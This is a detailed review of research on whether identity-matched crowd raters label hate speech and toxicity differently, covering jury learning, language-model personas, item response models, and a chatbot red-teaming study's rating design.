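*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how crowd workers labelled a dataset, includes a worked example that separates experience from group membership. The hypothetical researchers in the example expect people who have suffered online harassment to identify more tweets as toxic, and expect those people to come disproportionately from marginalised groups. On this view, group membership is useful only because it correlates with experience of harassment.

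Group membership can correlate with an experience and still be a poor way to screen for it. Suppose that 40% of a group's members have experienced serious harassment, compared with 20% of everyone else. If a team recruits only group members, 60% of its raters will lack the experience it was looking for. If the group makes up 13.4% of the platform, the team will also have excluded about three quarters of the people who do have that experience. Asking raters directly whether they have been seriously harassed would work better.

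Defenders of matching could answer that general harassment is the wrong experience to ask about. Few people other than Muslims and those mistaken for Muslims know what it is like to be abused for being Muslim. Group membership is a better proxy for an experience the more closely that experience is tied to the group, though many members will still have had little of it.

Not everyone who suffers abuse learns much from it. Táíwò writes that, looking back, he very rarely finds his own traumatic experiences educational. "Oppression is not a prep school", he writes, and he would bet that it damages people more often than it teaches them. He presents this as a personal conviction, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that the worst-treated raters will be the most perceptive.

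Members can also lack sympathy for their own group. A gay rater may hold common prejudices about trans people, and a Mexican American rater may resent recent migrants. Táíwò's main example of shared identity failing to protect people is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The emergency manager in charge when the city began drawing its water from the Flint River was African American, like many of the residents the water poisoned. State officials insisted that the water was safe, but residents eventually proved otherwise by working with scientists who had the laboratories to test it. Táíwò remarks that the residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone who understood how it felt to be poisoned. Targets of online abuse may likewise care more about whether it is removed than about who labels it.

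The point about prejudice is harder to use against matching than it looks, because someone has to decide which members are prejudiced. The Black woman who liked the promise of "flawless fairness" may have absorbed a beauty standard that demeans her, or she may be an adult who enjoyed an advert. A team that throws out her label puts its own judgement above hers, which supporters of matching wanted to prevent. Her answer counts as it stands if supporters think the group has a right to decide. But if they think the group knows better, they need an independent way to tell knowledge from internalised prejudice, and no matched dataset described so far has one.

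Smart and colleagues go further and question how far anyone can match content to a rater with the "correct" sociocultural lens. Raters get little information about where a text came from and can only guess at its author's intentions. Most of them also live in the Global South, while much of what they label comes from rich Western countries. A Black rater in Nairobi may share little more than a census category with the African Americans a post is about. Smart and colleagues still expect the choice of rater to matter, with more mistakes when the material is far from a rater's own life, as queer slang is for many outsiders.

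Fleisig and colleagues conclude that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement among raters. They report that race helps to predict disagreement in hate speech labelling, while gender and education do not. They advise collecting information about whatever is likely to divide raters on the task, and considering assigning items by expertise. Munir and colleagues complain that the usual practice treats raters as interchangeable "data processing units", but they also reject demographic proxies, which they say oversimplify identity. They want to match people to content by experience instead.

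Several of these critics favour matching of some kind and object only to using identity as the basis for it. Their complaint that random pools make workers interchangeable also applies to identity matching. Matching by gender, for example, makes any woman a substitute for any other woman.

### What an average difference can justify

Defenders of matching can accept most of this and still reply that they need only a difference on average. A company hiring strangers has to choose them somehow. If membership makes a good reading somewhat more likely, it is better than nothing, and the company can ask about it in a single question. Denton and colleagues allow that demographics "may serve as a form of expertise". *P1SCO* (2026), a study of more than 28,000 labels describing social interactions online, also gives defenders some support, since it found that demographically similar raters agreed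 with one another more than the whole pool did. But the study wasn't about abuse, and personality traits predicted labels too.

Defenders also reply that ignoring identity isn't neutral. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that combined labels disproportionately match white raters' answers. They also distinguish two meanings of "bias" that developers tend to confuse, statistical deviation and prejudice. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but if she understands the post better than the others do, the average may reflect prejudice. A team that ignores identity and trusts the average therefore adopts the majority's view, whether or not it means to.

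*Reevaluating the Contingent Yes* describes the same dilemma in politics. Scholars who say that women should represent women risk essentialising them, while scholars who admit that not every woman would represent women well seem to support leaving men in charge. Táíwò concedes that deference often improves on what came before it, and that the person deferred to may well know more than others in the room, but he thinks that improving on that history is a very low standard.

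That remark identifies the main weakness in the defenders' reply, which compares matching only with a random pool. The critics compare it with alternatives such as asking raters about their experience of abuse or testing whether they recognise coded language. An average difference between groups can't show that matching is better than these alternatives. If the difference exists only because one group has more of the relevant experience, asking about that experience should work better.

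The reply also doesn't justify everything that matched datasets do. An average difference is a reason to include in-group raters, and perhaps to give their answers extra weight. It is a poor reason to treat three in-group raters' verdict as correct and ignore everyone else's, because three people will often miss a difference of ordinary size. It also doesn't show whether "Asian" was a sensible category.

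In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge argues that people should put more effort into securing representatives who share their identity when the need is greater. A labelling team following this advice would match raters only for the kinds of post that in-group and out-group raters are known to read differently. To identify those kinds, it would first have to collect labels from both groups, as *ModelCitizens* did, so it would still have to pay for labels it hoped to do without later.

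## The middle position: hear the group without assigning work by identity

Some researchers accept that a target group's view should count but doubt that group members must label every item about the group. They try to recover the group's judgement indirectly by predicting it from labels members have already given, explaining to outsiders what members know, asking raters what they base their labels on, or having a language model answer as a member might. Any of these methods could spare minority raters a lot of work, but all of them still need real members.

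### Simulated juries

The most developed proposal is *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). It uses an ordinary dataset but keeps each rater's answers separate instead of combining them. The dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five raters from a pool of 17,280. Each rater had scored at least 20 comments and answered questions about themselves, including their gender, race and politics.

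The researchers then trained a model to predict how each rater would score a comment that nobody had labelled, much as film recommendation software predicts what a particular customer will enjoy. The model uses the comment's text, the groups the rater belongs to, and a set of numbers specific to that rater, learned from the rater's past labels. The group information helps when a rater has labelled very little, and the individual numbers capture how the rater differs from the group.

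Next, the developer fills the seats of a jury, which has 12 members by default. A seat can be as broad as "woman" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". For each new comment, the software draws raters from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this 100 times and uses the median, so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the outcome.

Suppose a comment contains a coded insult about Black people, and comments with an average score of 1 or more count as toxic. The model predicts an average score of 1.8 from Black raters and 0.7 from everyone else.

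| Black jurors out of 12 | Average predicted score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | Not toxic |
| 3 | 0.98 | Not toxic |
| 4 | 1.07 | Toxic |
| 6 | 1.25 | Toxic |
| 12 | 1.80 | Toxic |

Black raters would get roughly two seats in a pool that mirrored the US population. The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which here is two more Black jurors.

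The jury can also change with the comment. Gordon and colleagues give sample code that seats six women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and six Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Software does this item-by-item matching, so a woman who once scored 20 comments can serve on thousands of juries without reading any more abuse.

The jury model's predictions missed raters' actual scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same answer. The ordinary classifier had a much larger error for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the jury model's errors were almost equal (0.65 and 0.62). A version given only each rater's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so group information removed 0.09 points of error and information about the individual removed another 0.20. On this evidence, critics of matching are right that group membership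 reveals fairly little about a person, but a developer can still give a group more seats without assuming that its members agree.

An error of 0.61 is large when a score of 1 separates toxic from harmless. Averaging across jurors reduces the error because some individual errors cancel out. On 550 comments that ten real people had scored, the predicted average was off by 0.27.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found in the original dataset. On average, their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that had already divided raters. Nobody tested whether the new verdicts were better, and doing so would seem to require first deciding whose verdict was right.

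Someone also has to choose who sits on the jury. Of the 18 moderators who did this in Gordon and colleagues' study, 12 were White, two were Asian, three were multiracial and one didn't say. Gordon and colleagues admit that a developer could leave out a relevant group or include racists, and they want companies to publish the makeup of their juries so that people can challenge it. They also worry that a platform could blame its jury for the platform's own decisions.

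*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) later tested jury learning on five datasets. Jury learning often came close to the best method but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, even though its inventors had used that dataset. This may be because only 40% of the raters in the toxicity test data also appeared in the training data, compared with 85% or more for the other datasets. If so, the result is less damaging than it looks, because a jury draws only on raters who are already in the dataset.

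That restriction is also the method's main limit. The software won't fill a seat if too few raters fit it, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats that moderators asked for. Only 54 of the 424 Hispanic raters in the test data were conservative men. The gap was bigger for religion, because the dataset recorded how important religion was to each rater but not which religion it was, so nobody could have seated a Muslim or Jewish juror. To fill such seats, a company would have to recruit Muslim and Jewish raters, ask about their religion and pay them to label a varied set of comments.

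Even an accurate simulated jury would not satisfy supporters who think the group has a right to decide, because it only predicts how members would vote. The woman whose 20 labels help settle thousands of cases never sees those cases and can't change her mind about them.

### Predicting the target group's answer

In jury learning, developers choose the jurors, and they may not recognise which group a comment is about. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates this step. It uses the same toxicity data, plus a second dataset that records whom each post targets. One model identifies the group a comment targets. Another takes the comment and a short description of a rater, such as a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree, and predicts her score. Together, the models estimate how members of the target group would score the comment, so a team can find comments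 on which the group probably disagrees with the majority.

The system's error in predicting the target group's average score was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were. It also got better at predicting how much the group's members would disagree, which is useful because a team should be wary of a single in-group label when the group is split.

However, these averages often rest on very few people. Each comment had five raters. If they are drawn at random from a pool that is 13.4% Black, nearly three quarters of the comments with any Black raters have exactly one. For a small minority, the "group average" that the system tries to predict is therefore usually one person's opinion.

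The first model also makes many mistakes. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of the right groups for 81. A third of the groups it missed were racial and almost a quarter were religious. Such a mistake has the same effect as sending an item to the wrong raters in ordinary matching. The second model's accuracy varied by rater group. Its predictions for transgender raters were off by more than 1.24 points on average, but its predictions for nonbinary and Native American raters were among its most accurate.

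In the study, raters' views on whether toxic posts were a problem predicted their scores about as well as their race did. A model that knew only a rater's race, their view of toxic posts and which social media they used did as well as one that knew their race, gender, sexuality, education, politics and other demographic details. A team could therefore protect raters' privacy by predicting labels without asking for the most sensitive of these details. But it would still need to know which raters are gay to check its predictions for gay raters.

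Fleisig and colleagues call their model "no substitute for adequate representation" and suggest using it to find the comments on which a community's own opinion would be most valuable. Patton and colleagues' simple model in Chicago, which predicted where experts and students would disagree, could have been used in a similar way. In-group raters would then read only the flagged items and a random sample of the rest, to catch some of the insults the model missed.

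This plan fails where members of a group cannot safely identify themselves, as in the researchers' example of a country that persecutes them. Their labels would never enter the dataset, so the model could not learn from them.

### Teaching outsiders what insiders know

If out-group raters miss an insult because they don't know a word, the team could explain the word. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, think that raters sometimes disagree because they don't know slang or specialised language. They propose using knowledge graphs, which are databases that link terms to related facts. *Subjective Isms?* (2024) argues that the culture and period in which somebody makes a statement determine whether it invokes a stereotype, so the answer isn't a matter of taste. If so, outsiders could learn about a stereotype much as they learn other facts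 about a culture.

Researchers tried this with human raters in 2024. They added explanations to posts for hate speech terms that general raters were less likely to know, and compared the labels of target-group members with those of other raters before and after. Agreement between the two groups rose by up to 11.3% on average, as the other raters' labels moved closer to those of target-group members.

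Unlike Sap and colleagues' study of dialect, this experiment includes a comparison with insiders, but the improvement is modest. Even if 11.3% means percentage points rather than a share of the starting figure, an agreement score of 0.30 would rise only to about 0.41. Explaining the vocabulary apparently reduces the disagreement but leaves most of it.

Some of the remainder probably comes from what people associate with a word rather than what it means. Hoeken, Zarriess and Alacam (2024) collected about 4,000 examples of potentially hateful words in context, each labelled by three raters. Giving classifiers the words' dictionary definitions improved their predictions overall, but not when a word's hateful connotations varied. In those cases, information about the rater became more useful.

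A glossary also can't help with an insult made of ordinary words, such as "All Asians love kung fu movies." A note could explain that people use the line as a taunt, but the team would first have to learn this from someone who knew.

Automatic lookups alone are unlikely to give raters the background they need. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit* (2025) notes that they often fail to find relevant background because the software misidentifies what a post mentions or retrieves unrelated facts. The paper instead uses large language models to generate the background, but to help classifiers rather than human raters.

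Sometimes raters are missing the conversation around a post rather than insider knowledge, and most hate speech datasets leave that conversation out. Trained raters who labelled more than 10,000 YouTube comments twice agreed more when they could see the surrounding conversation. A team could try showing raters the thread before paying for anything more elaborate.

To inform outsiders, in-group members would write the notes and keep them up to date instead of labelling every item. In Chicago, the local experts could have explained once what "throwing down" a gang sign means, and the students could have applied the explanation to hundreds of photos. The team would still need some in-group labels to check that the notes were working.

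Notes might also make raters agree for the wrong reason. A rater who reads that a term "is often used as a slur" may take this as a hint about which label the team wants. The note then works like one of Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive guidelines, and whoever writes it has more influence over the labels than any rater. Even with a note, an outsider can understand an insult and still consider it trivial.

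### Asking raters what they draw on

Arzberger and colleagues call their method "reflexive annotating". They adapted it from the Social Identity Map, a worksheet for thinking about how one's social position affects one's views. Raters first name parts of their identity and reflect on how these influence them. They then rate how fair each text is, tag passages with the relevant parts of their identity, and briefly explain their judgement. The researchers had 30 crowd workers annotate two adverts this way and interviewed five of them for an hour each.

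With this method, nobody has to guess in advance which identity will matter, and raters can mention experiences that no demographic form lists. The exercise also slowed raters down. They tried to imagine how other people would read the text, often said they were unsure, and sometimes changed their minds. Their doubts could help decide who else should rate an item. For example, if a rater writes that she can't tell how a trans person would take a joke, it is worth showing the joke to a trans rater.

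The method is expensive. Raters spent 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each of their two labels cost about £2.40. At that rate, the 40,000 or so ratings in *ModelCitizens* would cost about £96,000 in pay. A large project would probably pay less per label, because some of the time went on an introduction that raters would need only once. But a platform that pays raters a few pence per label is unlikely to adopt even a much shorter version.

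A written explanation can also be more intrusive than a screening question. A gay rater's explanation, for example, may reveal what happened to him because he is gay, which a tick box would not. The study reports a tension between reflection and its emotional demands, including the feeling of exposure. An explanation doesn't prove what moved the rater either, since people can find reasons for a judgement after they have made it.

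Above all, asking raters about their experience doesn't bring anyone with the right experience into the pool. The researchers adjusted their recruitment filters to get a broader mix of gender, ethnicity and ability, but still had only one rater who identified as Asian, so they could have learned very little about how Asian people read a text. The method would work best with a balanced pool, where it could show which in-group raters had relevant experience and whether some out-group raters had it too. Nobody seems to have tried it on hate speech, where writing about one's own experience could be much more painful than it is with an advert.

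### Language models in place of people

The cheapest option is to recruit nobody and instruct a language model to answer as, for example, a Muslim woman in her thirties. Researchers call this assigned identity a persona.

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested personas on a dataset of about 136,000 labels that some 8,500 people had given to nearly 40,000 posts. For every label, they gave a model the demographic profile of the person behind it and asked it to label the same post, which produced a copy of the dataset with simulated raters. They then checked whether each rater group labelled posts about a given target group differently from everyone else, across 1,950 combinations such as atheists rating posts about women.

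Real raters differed significantly in 900 combinations (46%), but personas did in only 65 (3.3%). The model usually gave much the same labels whichever persona it was assigned.

In 36 combinations, both the people and the personas showed a significant difference. For these, the researchers compared bias intensity, which counts only the labels on which a group and the other raters disagree. It is +1 if the group always sees more hate than the others and −1 if it always sees less. The correlation between the human and persona figures was −0.105, which is close to zero. With only 36 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.2, but even a correlation of 0.2 would make personas a poor guide to whether a group sees more or less hate than other raters.

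Personas did slightly better at reflecting how frequent disagreement was (a correlation of 0.49). But some of their errors would be harmful in a real dataset. When the model played a Christian, it reported much less hate against bisexual people than it did otherwise. A team that used these labels to represent Christians would be recording how the model portrays them.

Giorgi and colleagues tested four small open models, all released by the end of 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested two somewhat newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, on 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, the collection that also supplied the posts for *ModelCitizens*. The next table gives Gemini's scores with and without a one-line persona, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

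| Group the statements are about | In-group persona | Out-group persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mexicans | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Muslims | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jews | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Women | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Gajewska and colleagues stress that in-group personas beat out-group ones, which is true in all six cases, though twice by less than 0.01. They also write that prompts without a persona typically scored between the two, but in their figures for the one-line personas, the model did best for every group without a persona. With in-group personas, it missed 59% of hateful statements on average, compared with 50% without a persona.

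The researchers also tried richer personas. Software picked keywords from a statement, looked them up on Wikipedia and used the results to write a biography. One biography described "Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth", a devout small-town Catholic who is wary of immigration. With these biographies, Gemini's in-group personas beat the plain prompt for four of the six groups. But the best result for statements about Black people came from a White persona (0.86, against 0.81 for the Black one). The background from Wikipedia may have helped more than the persona's identity did, which would make this another way of informing an outsider.

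A higher score also may not mean a closer match to the group. The answers counted as correct came from ordinary crowd workers rather than from members of each target group, so a persona that reproduced Muslim raters' views perfectly would lose points wherever Muslims disagreed with those workers.

*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists "essentializing identities" among six fallacies in the case for replacing human participants with language models. The criticism seems fair for this use of personas, because a one-line persona contains only the identity category and whatever the model's training text associates with it. A matched rater also has a life and opinions beyond the category, so she can give answers the team that hired her didn't expect.

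Xu and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that labels from personas matched human labels "moderately well" on their data, and they use persona labels to fill gaps where a dataset has few raters from a group, though the best way to mix the two depended on the dataset. Filling gaps is a more modest use than replacing human raters, but it is risky because the gaps are largest for the smallest groups, where a team has the fewest human labels to check the persona labels against.

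### Correcting a model with a few people

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, from March 2026, tests much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cites earlier findings that personas can exaggerate differences between groups and often do no better than a generic prompt. It also cites a 2025 paper by a different Wang and colleagues on how personas misrepresent minority viewpoints. In its method, a model does most of the labelling and a small number of people correct it.

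Suppose a model predicts how offensive raters over 50 would find 1,000 comments, and its average score is 1.5. Real people over 50 rate 25 of the comments, and their scores are on average 0.4 higher than the model's scores for the same comments. The corrected estimate is 1.9, with a margin of error that depends on how much the 25 differences vary. The method also identifies which groups the model predicts badly and spends more of the budget on raters from those groups. It then reweights the answers so that the extra raters don't distort the result.

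Corrections from real people greatly improved the offensiveness estimates. Each estimate's margin of error was meant to contain the group's true average at least 90% of the time. It did so 13% of the time for GPT-5.2 with personas and 95% of the time with the corrections. For people over 50, the corrections reduced the persona estimate's error from 28 percentage points to 5, using an average of only 26 labels from people of that age. On politeness, GPT-5.2 alone was almost as accurate on average as the corrected method, though not for the oldest group.

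Having human raters mattered more than how they were chosen. When the researchers corrected the model with randomly chosen raters, the average error across age groups on the offensiveness task was 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 with targeted raters. Targeting reduced the error for the over-50s, but by less than half a point.

Collecting a few dozen labels from each group takes much less work than matching every item. But the main tests compared age groups, and a team that wanted to know what Muslims think of posts about Muslims would still have to find Muslim raters, which means learning raters' religion, and show them the posts. The method also estimates a group's average over a whole collection of texts. A company could use it to learn that Muslim users find its comment section more offensive than other users do, but not to decide which comments to remove.

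## Do in-group raters label differently, and in which direction?

Matching raters to items, or predicting what matched raters would say, is worthwhile only if in-group raters label items differently from other raters. Five large studies have compared in-group raters with others and found differences, mostly small on average. In-group raters were stricter in some studies and more lenient in others, and the direction sometimes differed between groups within a single study.

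### Small averages and large disagreements

Goyal and colleagues hired three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. A control pool recruited at random would have included some members of both groups and blurred the comparison. Candidates first had to answer at least 75% of 50 practice questions correctly. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about the two groups out of this test so that it wouldn't teach raters a "correct" way to label such comments.

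All three pools then labelled the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers chose comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each comment, producing 382,500 sets of answers. Raters judged whether a comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and whether it contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat.

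The next table compares each specialised pool's odds of giving a harsher answer with the control pool's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means the two pools have the same odds.

| What raters judged | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
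| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If control raters called 10% of comments identity attacks, an odds ratio of 1.10 would mean that LGBTQ raters called 10.9% identity attacks. With so many ratings, even a gap this small is statistically significant. The ratios for threats are larger, but the pools' average answers differed by a full point for only about one comment in 200.

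The published ratios could understate the in-group effect because they combine all the comments. Only about a third of the comments the African American pool read were about African Americans.

The pools differed more on individual comments than in their overall averages. On the four-point toxicity scale, the African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did for 12.5%. These gaps ran in both directions about equally often, so they almost cancelled out overall. Some of them must be due to chance, since each pool's average for a comment came from only five people.

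On the comments where the pools' ratings differed most, the control pool was stricter. It judged 7.2% of them toxic, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool. In the comparison with the LGBTQ pool, the control pool judged 6.6% toxic and the LGBTQ pool 5.3%, although LGBTQ raters were slightly stricter than control raters overall.

Goyal and colleagues recommend specialised pools for comments that mention identity, partly because such comments made up 71% of the comments with a large gap between the pools' averages, but only about 50% of those with identical averages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about two thirds of the sample mentioned one of the two groups by design, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect if identity made no difference. The 50% is further from that two-thirds share, but it may simply reflect bland comments that nobody in any pool found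 toxic.

The disagreements between the pools are clearer in individual comments. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, found it toxic to say sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. The reverse happened with a comment pointedly noting that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. Four of five control raters objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but no LGBTQ rater did. Every LGBTQ rater and no control rater objected to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour.

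The researchers chose these examples from the 100 comments with the biggest gaps, so they don't show how common such cases are. If the in-group raters were right, the examples suggest that control raters made two kinds of mistake. Control raters seem to have reacted to the mere mention of race or sexuality in comments that sympathised with the group or mocked prejudice, and to have missed hostility in comments with a polite or factual tone.

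### Separating the comment from the rater

Comparing averages can mislead when raters label different comments. One rater may report more hate than another because she is stricter or because she got worse comments. Exam boards have a similar problem when examiners mark different essays, and they often handle it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the quality of the work and the strictness of the examiner separately.

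*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) applied an item response model to hate speech ratings from about 10,000 raters, covering about 50,000 comments on Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Raters said which groups a comment targeted and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised the group and whether it called for violence. Most questions had five answers, ordered from least to most hateful.

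The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer, such as "strongly agree", rather than the next milder one, "agree":

log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

On the left, p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the harsher answer and p<sub>k−1</sub> the probability of the milder one. Four things determine the ratio between them:

- θ is how hateful the comment is. A higher value makes the harsher answer more likely.
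- δ is the difficulty of the survey question. A comment must be much more hateful to get a high score for promoting genocide than for being disrespectful.
- α is the rater's severity. The name is confusing, because a rater with high severity needs more convincing before choosing a hateful answer.
- τ<sub>k</sub> is how rarely raters choose that particular answer, since some steps on a scale are harder to take than others.

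Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0.5, α is 0.4 and τ is 0.6. The right-hand side is then 0, so the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If her severity, α, were 0.05 instead, the right-hand side would be 0.35. The odds of the harsher answer would rise to e<sup>0.35</sup>, or 1.42 to 1, which is a probability of 59%.

To find out whether identity mattered, the model was fitted separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, giving each rater two severity scores. The difference between them is the rater's "lean", which is positive if she reports hate more readily when the target is Black. Leans were calculated for 4,276 raters who had labelled both kinds of comment.

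The median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. The typical Black rater's odds of giving a harsher answer were 1.42 times as high when an equally hateful comment targeted a Black person instead of a white person. The typical white rater's odds were 0.97 times as high, which is practically no difference. If both raters had a 50% chance of choosing the harsher of two answers about a comment targeting a white person, their chances for an equally hateful comment targeting a Black person would be 59% for the Black rater and 49% for the white rater.

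This is clearer evidence of an in-group effect than Goyal and colleagues' averages because it compares each rater with herself, so being strict about everything doesn't give her a lean. But raters vary widely around the medians, with many Black raters leaning towards comments about white people and many white raters leaning the other way. The two sets of comments contained about 27,000 labelled copies in all, so raters with a lean had labelled, on average, at most about six each. Much of the spread could come from having so little information about each person.

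When the researchers tested each rater's lean separately, most leans were not significantly different from zero. Among the raters who passed a loose significance test, white raters were much less sensitive than Black raters to comments about Black people. About one rater in ten would pass that test by chance even if nobody leaned, so it can't reliably identify which raters do.

A further version of the model covers eight racial groups at once by adding a term for the combination of rater and target:

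log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub> + μ

Here μ depends on the rater's race and the race the comment targets. It has 64 values, one for each pairing, and eight of them describe people rating comments about their own group. Most of those eight were positive, meaning raters were more likely to find hate in comments about their own group. The values for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were statistically significant, but only those for white and Black raters would remain so after a standard correction for making eight comparisons. Latino raters had labelled many comments but showed no clear effect.

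The result for white raters weakens the explanation that in-group strictness comes from special knowledge of oppression. White Americans have experienced much less racial abuse than Black Americans, yet they too were stricter about comments targeting their own group. Loyalty, or taking an insult personally, would explain both results. Sachdeva and colleagues welcome sensitivity that helps minorities but reject any that reinforces white supremacy. That is a moral judgement about whose sensitivity should count, and it can't be derived from the model.

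Two features of the data also limit what we can conclude from the model. Each comment's hatefulness score comes from the same raters' answers, so it reflects the consensus of a mostly white pool. If nearly all raters underestimated a certain kind of abuse, the model would give it a low score. The raters also decided whom a comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately on race (alpha of 0.67). A rater who takes offence may be more likely to think that a comment is about her.

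### The same data, counted differently

Giorgi and colleagues, whose work on personas appeared earlier, also measured whether people labelled hate against their own group differently. They used the public version of the corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues had studied. Both papers therefore analyse the same set of raters, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Giorgi and colleagues used only the final survey question, which asked whether a comment was hate speech and allowed "yes", "no" or "unclear". They studied 29 identities that described both raters and targets, covering age, gender, race, religion and sexuality. For each identity, they compared the labels members gave to comments about their group with everyone else's labels for the same comments.

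For 16 of the 29 identities, members and outsiders differed significantly in how much hate they reported. Members reported more hate for ten identities and less for six. The significance test was fairly lenient, although the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Most of the differences were small. Bias intensity, which runs from −1 to +1 and counts only labels on which the two sides disagree, was usually between −0.25 and 0.25. A value of 0.25 means that in-group raters gave the harsher label in five of every eight disagreements and the milder label in the other three. The differences were much larger for transgender people, older people and Mormons, but only 60 of the corpus's roughly 8,000 raters were Mormon, so a few unusual people could have produced the result for Mormons.

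This analysis finds six groups more lenient about themselves, whereas the item response model mostly found raters stricter. One reason for the difference is that this analysis covers many more kinds of identity than race. Another is that it doesn't subtract a group's general strictness. Older raters reported more hate against most targets, and teenagers and young adults reported less. If pensioners find more hate in comments about pensioners, they may find more hate in everything. The item response model would include that habit in α, the rater's severity, whereas Giorgi and colleagues' method counts it as an in-group difference.

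Which method is better depends on what a team wants to know. A team about to hire older raters for comments about older people needs to know the total difference in their labels, including the part due to general strictness. A researcher who wants to know whether group membership gives people special insight into abuse of their group has to remove the effect of general strictness.

Whether a difference shows up also depends on how many possible answers raters have. Sachdeva and colleagues examined a comment arguing that women don't need to be funny because men will sleep with them anyway. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups mostly agreed that it wasn't hate speech. A dataset with only a yes-or-no question about hate speech would have recorded no difference.

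A smaller study, *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* (Wojatzki, Horsmann and colleagues, 2018), suggests that the gap also depends on how extreme the content is. Women and men judged 400 assertions about women. The two groups rated the most hateful assertions consistently, but according to Sachdeva and colleagues, the women were more likely than the men to see hate speech in the political and personal ones. The 2018 study also found that people hardly ever called an assertion hateful if they agreed with it, so some differences between women and men may be differences of opinion.

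### Matched raters and a chatbot's rules

Weidinger and colleagues tested matching in conditions closer to a company's own work. They collected 8,360 dialogues in which 225 testers tried to make a Google DeepMind chatbot break a safety rule. Each tester received automatically generated instructions specifying the rule to attack, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Testers then chose a topic and talked to the chatbot for about 16 turns on average.

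The target could be a race, a gender or a combination such as Black women. Two matched raters then judged the dialogue, and a third arbitrated if their judgements were far apart. Most arbitrators weighed points from both raters rather than just siding with one, and the researchers kept all three judgements.

The researchers also sent some dialogues to out-group raters to measure the effect of matching. The next table shows how often each group thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

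| Rule | In-group raters | Out-group raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% | Not significant (p = 0.37) |

In-group raters were clearly stricter about hate speech, flagging nine more dialogues in every hundred. The gap for stereotypes was small and could easily be chance. This is surprising, because supporters of matching would probably expect inside knowledge to matter most for stereotypes.

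The paper reports inconsistent rates for the two rules combined. It gives the in-group rate as 45% throughout, but the out-group rate is 30% in the text, 39% in the main table and 38% in an appendix. If out-group raters found violations in 41% of dialogues under each rule, the combined rate should also be about 41%. Using 30% would make the effect of matching look more than twice as large as using 38% or 39%, so it is better to ignore that figure and use the separate results for each rule.

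The study's design also allows explanations other than insight. Only 17% of the dialogues in the comparison had both in-group and out-group raters, while 59% had only in-group raters and 24% had only out-group raters. The comparison is therefore largely between different dialogues, and in-group raters would look stricter if they happened to get worse ones.

The instructions may also have influenced the raters. A notice for matched raters said that members of a group are the best judges of harm to it because of their lived experience, and it listed the groups from whose perspective each rater was "best suited" to judge. Raters could reasonably conclude that the company expected them to find harm that others would miss. This makes it a serious concern here that, as critics worry, matched raters may give the answer they think the customer wants.

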